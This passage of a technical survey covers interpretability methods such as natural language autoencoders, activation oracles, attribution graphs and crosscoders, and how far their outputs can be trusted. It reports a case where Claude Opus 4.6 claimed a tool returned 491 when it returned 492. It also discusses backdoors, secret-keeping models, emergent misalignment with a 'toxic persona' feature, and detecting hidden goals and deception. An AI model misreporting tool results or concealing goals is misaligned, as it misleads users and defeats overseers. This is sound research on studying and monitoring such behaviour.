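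Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, which trains a verbalizer and a reconstructor with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also treats the two proposals as independent. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had sketched a similar architecture in 2023. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later applied Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recipe to Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA trained for the original model loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned descendants. Researchers therefore don't need a new NLA for every version of a model, and could use the existing one to look for variables that fine-tuning has introduced.

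### The user who seemed to be Russian

The clearest example of an unforeseen variable comes from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English, and the replies did not show why.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over a conversation that ended in a Russian reply. The descriptions suggested that the model had come to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

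They then counted the references to languages in the descriptions from five conversations, each with a switch to a different language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish). References to the language of the reply appeared persistently, well before the model started writing in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

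Since this representation arose without any plausible cue, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left its reply in Russian, the model would have learned that some English prompts call for a Russian answer, and training would have rewarded it for detecting faint signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data like this.

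The evidence is good but incomplete. The model switched languages in all five conversations, so they do not show how often the descriptions refer to a foreign language when the model then answers in English. The faulty data fit the explanation well, but retraining the model without them would test the cause more directly. The case is still stronger than most examples of discovery from sparse autoencoders, because the description led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model.

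Native language is an ordinary variable, and a researcher could easily train a probe for it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a related test, which uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages and checks whether an NLA can reveal a writer's native language from a model's activations. In the Opus case, no one had thought to look for this variable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they can hardly imagine what question would have led them to it with a supervised method. This may be too strong, since Huang and colleagues had already trained a decoder on questions about a user's attributes. Asking "What does the model assume about this user?" might have been enough, though that question is easier to think of after reading the answer.

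### Description with and without a question

The methods differ in what a researcher has to supply for each new variable:

| Method | Needed for each new variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A name and labelled examples | One of a fixed set of values |
| Activation oracle | A question | An answer in words |
| Concept decoder | A question, or nothing to read the concepts alone | An answer and a list of active concepts |
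| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing | A description of four or five passages |

Oracles and NLAs also differ in how much their output counts as evidence. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle can say yes because it sounds plausible. An NLA gets no such cue, so if it mentions Russian when describing an activation from an English conversation, the idea came either from the activation or from the verbalizer's invention. The mention is stronger evidence than the oracle's yes because the verbalizer could have invented a great many other things.

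Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 5% chance beforehand that the model represents the user as Russian. An oracle says yes 90% of the time if this is true, and 40% of the time if it is false. An NLA's description mentions Russian 30% of the time if it is true, but only 0.5% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a yes from the oracle is

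$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.4} \approx 0.11$$

and after a mention in the description it is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.005} \approx 0.76$$

Questions are better than unprompted descriptions for ruling out a possibility, although they are worse for raising one. With the same numbers, a "no" from the oracle lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.9%, but a description that doesn't refer to Russian lowers it only to about 3.6%.

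An unprompted mention is weaker evidence if someone reads thousands of descriptions and picks the strangest claim, because some odd claims will turn up by chance. To address this in the language case, the researchers counted references to the language over whole conversations and compared them with references to other languages.

Another weakness of oracles is that their answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple changes of wording raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. They also found the oracles' false answers harder to recognise than an NLA's, because an oracle can produce a convincing story based on the question. Karvonen and colleagues also report that oracles, which had not been trained to express uncertainty, often guessed wrong.

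But asking an oracle a question can reveal variables that an NLA would leave out. An NLA is trained to write descriptions that reduce the total error, and describing a variable that accounts for 0.1% of the variance can, on its own, raise the FVE by at most 0.001. Since a description has only a few hundred words, training does little to make the verbalizer mention such a variable. Xiao and Wilson found a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders, which mainly learn whatever varies most. An oracle does not favour high-variance variables in this way, so it may find the variable if someone asks about it. Neither method will help if the model cannot put the information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this could happen with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, because a model may respond to the trigger without being able to describe it.

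The computation needed to run an NLA also affects what it can find. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to decide where to look. In the language case, they could choose which conversations to read by looking for foreign replies, but they would have no such clue for a variable that has not yet affected the model's behaviour.

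## How far can the descriptions be believed?

An NLA's descriptions can score well without being true, as long as they differ from one another in ways the reconstructor can use.

### A perfect score with false captions

Suppose the four points in the table are a model's activations on four texts. One verbalizer writes a different false caption for each point. Another writes true captions but gives both recipes the same one.

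| Text | Activation | False captions | True captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | (1, 0) | A submarine manual | A recipe |
| Soup recipe | (0, 1) | A love letter | A recipe |
| Court ruling | (−1, 0) | A train timetable | A court ruling |
| Football report | (0, −1) | A weather forecast | A football report |

With the false captions, a reconstructor can learn that "a submarine manual" stands for (1, 0), and so on for the rest. Its error is zero, so the FVE is 1. With the true captions, it cannot tell the recipes apart. Its best guess for both is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5 each time. The average activation is (0, 0), so the variance is 1 and

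$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{(0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4}{1} = 0.75$$

The false captions score better. The warm start and the penalty on changes in wording make such a code less likely in real NLAs, but neither checks whether a description is true.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that explains what it does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description calls it the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved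 the reconstruction.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted the explanation that the model uses Texas as a step from Dallas to Austin. A reconstruction score cannot test this, because a description such as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas without showing how the model uses it.

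One objection is that the explanatory words do matter, because researchers have changed a model's behaviour by editing them and steering with the result. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited words correspond to a different region of activation space, and that the evidence about what the state does came from steering, not from the score. Their reply seems right, so the argument is a reason not to trust the score, but it leaves open how often the descriptions are false in practice.

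They propose that researchers test a sample of the explanatory claims by intervention and report these claims separately from the identifying ones. Researchers should also publish the error rate for claims they can check and assume the rate for other claims is at least as high. This is a sensible precaution, although nothing guarantees that the two rates are related. The harder problem, as Šekrst and Geld point out, is that independent evidence is scarcest for hidden goals and deception, where people would most like to use an NLA.

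### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the NLA's descriptions into claims and judged whether the text supported each one. Claims about a text's themes were supported more often than claims about specifics. Researchers who later tested the method's robustness report the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations.

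Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. A reader can easily find such an error by checking the passage, but would find the claim convincing otherwise. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests.

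These figures cover only claims about the input. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model suspects or plans something, so the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower.

### Starting from false statements

The robustness researchers also tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries that Claude writes for its warm start. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the summaries. In one run, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions within 100 steps, about 12% of the training. In another run, the summaries expressed a love of Carthage throughout, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. The researchers attribute this to the length limit on descriptions, since words that reveal nothing about the activation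 take up space that more useful words could fill.

False statements about the text were much harder to remove. For this run, the researchers told Claude to write only false statements, and it mostly did, although it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the claims in the finished descriptions.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
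| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE but did little to make the claims true, and it made the ordinary NLA less accurate. The 7.6% is not comparable with the 64% for themes in Opus 4.6, because the model, the judge and the amount of training data all differ. Still, the Opus NLA's claims were more accurate even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so a higher FVE does not necessarily mean more accurate claims.

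A few correct words may be enough for a good reconstruction. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. For a passage about exercises to do after using a squat machine, the ordinary NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, and the NLA that started from falsehoods described a book. Both descriptions were wrong, but both mentioned exercise and the break in the text at "exer". The false claims could also help if they vary with the text in a regular way, because a reconstructor can learn which errors go with which texts and use them much like the false captions in the table.

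### Telling a true description from a near copy

Someone monitoring a model may need to know whether a user asked about trademarks or about copyright. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï tests whether a reconstructor can make this kind of distinction. The test uses a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from real chat conversations. It turns a candidate description $c$ into a vector and measures how closely this points in the direction of the real activation $h$:

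$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(\text{AR}(c),\, h)$$

The NLA's description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model alter one, two or four claims in each description and leave almost everything else unchanged. The original beat these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time. When only one claim was altered, it won 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, so that result could be due to chance.

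Changing one claim in a description, in one case by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", moved the reconstructed activation an average of 0.06 degrees further from the original activation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further away. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to wording than to facts, though both effects are small compared with its usual error of about 22 degrees.

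The test may make the reconstructor look worse than it is, because it assumes that the NLA's own description is true. If the original claim was already false, the rival only swaps one false claim for another, and the original has no reason to win. Suppose this was so in half the comparisons, and that the original won 50% of those. Its success rate $p$ in the other half would then follow from

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5\,p = 0.602$$

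which gives $p = 0.70$. That is better than 60%, but still a long way from the perfect record against other conversations.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion by changing claims one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction worsens. In a released NLA for the same family of models, the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The real share is probably higher, because in a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected that topic only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it mostly reflects the general subject of the text.

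Dingeto also found private codes in an artificial setting, where a template generated the texts and the true content of each activation was known. In all five runs of ordinary training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. The code mostly failed when the reconstructor had been trained separately, with the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction falling from 53–89% to 8–23%.

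The NLAs for real language models show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly each time. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when he substituted another conversation's description. The false claims in these NLAs therefore seem to be mostly ordinary errors that the training does not penalize.

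### Does the reader add its own knowledge?

Even a true statement may come from the reading model's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this for two older methods, Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA data. They define privileged information as information that someone can get by looking inside a model but not by prompting it.

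The first experiment repeated a standard test, which asks for facts such as the currency of a country that a text mentions. With Llama 3, the trained reader averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw the text but no activations. With Ministral, the trained reader scored 61%, while using the text alone scored 68%. Patchscopes scored 38% with Llama 3 and 27% with Ministral. Good results on this test therefore do not show that a method reads anything from the activations beyond the input.

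Li and colleagues next fine-tuned a target model on the biographies of invented people and asked the readers about them. When the details matched what each person's name suggested, the trained reader got the country of origin right 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they invented both the names and the details, both methods scored zero on every question, even though the fine-tuned model had learned the biographies.

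They also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the reader instead of the target. The trained reader still gave answers that matched these facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some matches were probably lucky, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the target had no information about these people, so any accuracy above chance could only have come from the reader's own training.

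This is a practical problem for activation oracles, which work much like the trained reader. When asked about a model's knowledge, an oracle may answer from knowledge that only the oracle has, and the answer will look the same. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on more varied data recovered some invented biographies, so the zero is not a fixed limit. But their accuracy was low, and a short answer gives a researcher little else to check against the text. An NLA's longer description at least contains other claims, and errors in those may serve as a warning.

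### What the model knows but does not report

Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing report a more favourable result for NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They chose three facts that a model might use to predict text but would not normally state: the age of a blog's author, when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact using 32 wordings of the question, giving it either the text or only an NLA's descriptions of its own activations at several points in the text.

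For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the descriptions. It seems to represent information about authors that it does not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text did contain the information.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. A strong model that reads the text is the better choice for identifying an author's native language, but it cannot tell us whether Qwen3-8B has inferred that language. Finding an unanticipated variable requires knowing what the network under study has inferred.

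NLAs did worse on questions about the causes of behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and a judge used the descriptions to decide whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They also cite a later study led by Karvonen, in which NLAs and other activation methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

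### Training for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. After the usual 500 steps of reinforcement learning, they trained for 50 more with a language model as judge. The judge gave each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for how well its claims matched the text and several likely continuations. The reward became

$$r = -\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2 + 0.0213 \times \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

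where $z$ is the description. A score of 5 leaves the reward unchanged, a 9 adds 0.0213, and a 1 subtracts the same amount.

This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Using the judge from the start worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to write vague descriptions. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly referred to Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the judge throughout mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university, which is true but not very useful.

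Even in the short version, the judge cannot check claims about the model's inner state, which matter most for discovery, so it neither rewards nor penalises them. The trained NLAs also became worse at mentioning concepts that the researchers had added to the activations by steering. Bazzani and Mossing do not explain this, but the reward may be the cause, because it discourages claims that the text does not support, and an added concept is not in the text. The reward could also make NLAs less likely to mention a real variable that has no visible cue in the text, such as Claude Opus 4.6's assumption that an English-speaking user was Russian.

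Longer training on reconstruction alone can make the descriptions less informative in some respects. Scores on every evaluation improved during the first 100 steps, but some then fell while the reconstructions kept improving. The descriptions became less likely to reveal when a book was written, or to name a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen3-8B had solved without writing out its reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have displaced this information. Choosing the NLA with the highest FVE could therefore give researchers less information about the variables they are looking for.

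Dingeto changes the target model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, trains small linear probes together with the model:

$$\min\; L_{\text{language}} + w\, L_{\text{probes}}$$

The second term penalises the model when the probes cannot read chosen facts from its activations, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. In the artificial setting, new NLAs then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small real model, NLAs stated the facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP and almost never without it. A separate probe could distinguish the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.82 without RECAP. The probe remained reliable when Dingeto altered descriptions to make false claims score well on reconstruction.

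RECAP may be useful for monitoring a variable that people already worry about, but it is little help with one that nobody anticipated, because someone has to choose the facts before training begins.

### Choosing which claims to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details, and their error rates support this. They also give more weight to claims that appear at several tokens. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens.

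Recurrence is an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true. Neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them, so ten mentions are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A real variable may also appear only briefly. In models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appeared in the descriptions far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else. Discarding every claim that did not recur could therefore have removed the secret word.

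Some further evidence comes from deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this order reflects how close a claim is to the text's content, and that true claims come first only because they are usually the closest. Results for single descriptions are also noisy, so this check is better for comparing large groups of claims than for deciding whether to believe a particular claim.

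The simplest way to check a claim about the text is to read the text. An NLA's description is a reasonable source of hypotheses about the model, but it is weak evidence for them by itself, even when the claim is thematic and appears at many tokens.

### What may not fit into words

A description can also mislead by leaving something out. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, a probe could recover certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. The facts were simple and had ordinary names, so the NLA had the words for them but had not learned to report them.

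The choice of layer can have the same effect. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of the secret words it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. An NLA that took in 28 layers at once also did better on these words. A researcher who read only the layer 24 descriptions might have concluded that the model had no secret.

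Some information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as one possible reason that accuracy on their classification test rose only from 83% to 86% during training, though the activation may not have contained the information needed to score higher. With an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that is noise and how much the model uses.

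A probe for the missing variable can help tell these possibilities apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activation and the verbalizer failed to report it. Researchers cannot run this check for something they have no concept of, such as the imagined attack on a computer's memory.

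## Can a variable be found by working backward from behaviour?

Sparse autoencoders, clustering and activation verbalization all start from the activations, which contain far more than anyone can read. Researchers can also start from a single output they want to explain, such as an unexpected word, and look for the internal quantities that produced it. This narrows the search, because much of what a network represents on a given input has little effect on its next word. Researchers also don't need to name the variable in advance.

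### Activation times gradient

The most direct way to test whether a feature contributed to an output is to remove it and run the network again. With millions of features this would take too long, so researchers estimate all the effects at once. For a feature with strength $a$ and an output with score $y$, the estimate is

$$\text{attribution} = a \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

The gradient, $\partial y / \partial a$, is how much the score changes per unit of the feature's strength. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features. Multiplying a feature's gradient by its strength gives roughly how far the score would fall if the feature were switched off. The table uses invented numbers for a model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

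| Feature | Strength | Gradient of the score for "Austin" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A capital comes next | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| English text | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The feature for English text is the strongest but contributes nothing to the choice of "Austin". The California feature also scores zero because it is inactive, although the model's answer depends on it staying inactive.

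The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate as the feature is removed. If $y = \max(0,\ a - 2)$ and $a = 3$, the estimate is 3, but removing the feature lowers the score by only 1. Backup routes make the estimate too low. If either of two features is enough to bring a score to its maximum, both gradients are zero and the method misses both features.

### Building an attribution graph

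Attributing an output to features does not show what activated those features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore repeat the calculation for each feature, working back through earlier features to the words of the prompt. They call the resulting network of contributions an attribution graph.

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLPs, whose nonlinear computation makes it hard to tell how much each input contributed to the output. The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer test model, they trained a transcoder with 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed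 the same on about half of the test prompts.

That is too inaccurate to explain a particular output, so they adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, from the original model and hold them fixed. With these and a few similar constants in place, the replacement gives exactly the original output, and each feature's contribution to a later one is

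$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the later one. A feature's contributions add up to its total input. If "Texas" receives 1.2 from "Dallas", 0.5 from "state" and 0.3 from error terms, its input is 2.0, and 15% of that has no explanation. Error terms have no inputs of their own, so the trail ends at them.

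Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and the next step is to prune them. Ameisen and colleagues convert each feature's inputs into shares of the total, ignoring their signs, so "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas". Suppose that "Texas" supplies half of the input to "Austin" and "Dallas" supplies another 10% directly. The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is then $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4$. For the whole graph, with the shares in a table $A$, the influence along paths of every length is

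$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Researchers keep the nodes in the graph with the most influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, rather than from error terms and discarded nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27.

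Researchers then read examples for the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the graph by intervening in the original model. The experiment that replaced Texas with California and changed the answer to "Sacramento" was one such test.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

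Tracing back from "rabbit" led to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", so the plan seems to have shaped the middle of the line as well as its end.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed both planned words and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. One of their sample lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

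Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. Later work supports the basic finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an NLA's description, along with the related words, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares planning across language models and reports circuits similar to those in Haiku.

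The researchers had considered planning and expected not to find it, so the rhyme is a surprising answer to a question they had already asked. The same study has a better example of an unanticipated variable. While tracing how Haiku adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They then looked at other texts that activated it, and some of these were lists of academic references.

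In one such list, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph contained the familiar addition features, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

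Haiku was evidently using the journal's founding date, which the reference does not give and nobody had thought to look for. The researchers needed the graph to pick this feature out of 30 million. They also needed to read the feature's other examples, because the sum they started with has nothing to do with journals.

### The tool returned 492

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a more practical use of an attribution graph, in Anthropic's pre-release audit of the model. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported surprising results from its tools. In one case, the user asked it to run code for a problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

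Features related to deception and to software bugs were active in this conversation, so the auditors investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user. The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. A feature for "ends in 91" became active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When the model read the tool's result, a feature for "ends in 92" was active. Both features influenced the reply through attention, the first more strongly.

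The deception features became active only after the model wrote "491". Free-form descriptions of the activations at that point also mentioned deception. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" The model therefore seems to have used a stored answer first and registered the mismatch afterwards.

A list of active features would have supported the wrong explanation here, because it doesn't separate features that produced the answer from features that responded to it. The two competing numbers are good evidence for the innocent explanation. The absence of deception features before the answer is weaker evidence, since dictionaries miss many variables. It is also unclear why the model attributed its own number to the tool instead of pointing out the conflict.

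Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as an example of using easy-to-read NLA descriptions to suggest a hypothesis and the more laborious graph to check it.

### When a graph misses the variable

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. Anthropic reports that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

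Some of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly answered "B", and the graph traced this to the letter beside the correct option. But the graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information had affected the answer by directing attention to the option. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Someone tracing this answer would want to find that variable, but the graph had left it out.

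Gaps in the dictionary can also end the search early. When a user asked for malicious code in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

Inactive features cause a subtler problem. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but are suppressed by features for familiar names. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar and invents an answer, the suppressed features explain the mistake but do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". To choose that comparison, they had to suspect that familiarity mattered.

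A feature's name can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues read only examples from ordinary text, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. This happened even in two-digit addition, where researchers can test every possible input.

The connections in the graph are moderately reliable. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew with each further layer, so short chains of features are more trustworthy than long ones.

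Some interventions are also weaker tests than they appear. The usual technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Changes in the model's output, as in the rhyme example, are better evidence.

Other groups can now run their own checks using software for making graphs of open models, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

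### Comparing a model before and after training

Sometimes the behaviour that needs explaining is a general change after further training, with no single output to trace. Researchers can then look for variables that the model represents differently before and after. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from the same feature strengths:

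$$\hat{x}_{\text{before}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{before}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{after}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{after}}$$

Each feature has one strength, $f_i$, but a separate direction for each model. If its direction has almost no length in the earlier model, the feature may represent something that training introduced. (A crosscoder can also cover several layers of one model, and Anthropic used that kind for its graphs of Opus 4.6.)

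The sparsity penalty can make an old variable look new. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its direction should have length 0.2 in the earlier model. With a penalty of 0.5 times the length $\ell$, training minimises $(0.2 - \ell)^2 + 0.5\,\ell$. This expression increases for all $\ell \geq 0$, so training sets the length to zero. The variable then seems to be missing from the earlier model, although it was weakly represented there.

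*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used an ordinary sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o before its chat training, applied it to models before and after the narrow training, and looked for features whose average strength had changed.

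They then steered with these features to see which affected behaviour. Feature 10 was the most effective at making the original model misaligned, and subtracting its direction from misaligned models made harmful answers less frequent. In GPT-4o's original training data, the documents that activated this feature most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chat conversations, it was active on jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the model to adopt a different character. They named it the "toxic persona" feature.

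The intervention works in both directions, which is much stronger evidence than the change in strength alone. The result also suggests why narrow training has such broad effects, since a model that takes on an unpleasant character will behave badly on many topics. But the method is biased towards explanations in which an existing variable becomes stronger or weaker, because an autoencoder trained only on the earlier model is unlikely to include a variable that the narrow training created.

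A comparison also has to exclude ordinary effects of the new subject matter. Training a model on medical advice, good or bad, will make it represent medicine more strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up its comparison so that such shifts cancel out. For each domain, it then takes the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most.

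The final selection from these lists is manual and gives priority to features whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery, and to suppressed features for refusal and empathy. This is a sensible way to find more persona features, but it would probably drop a feature with a harmless-sounding description, even if that feature had caused the change for a reason nobody expected.

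### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and strong players would like to understand much of how it plays. It chooses each move by searching possible continuations with the help of a neural network. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues used that search to look for concepts that human players lack.

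They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that gave the preferred line a higher score at each step $t$:

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \geq v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

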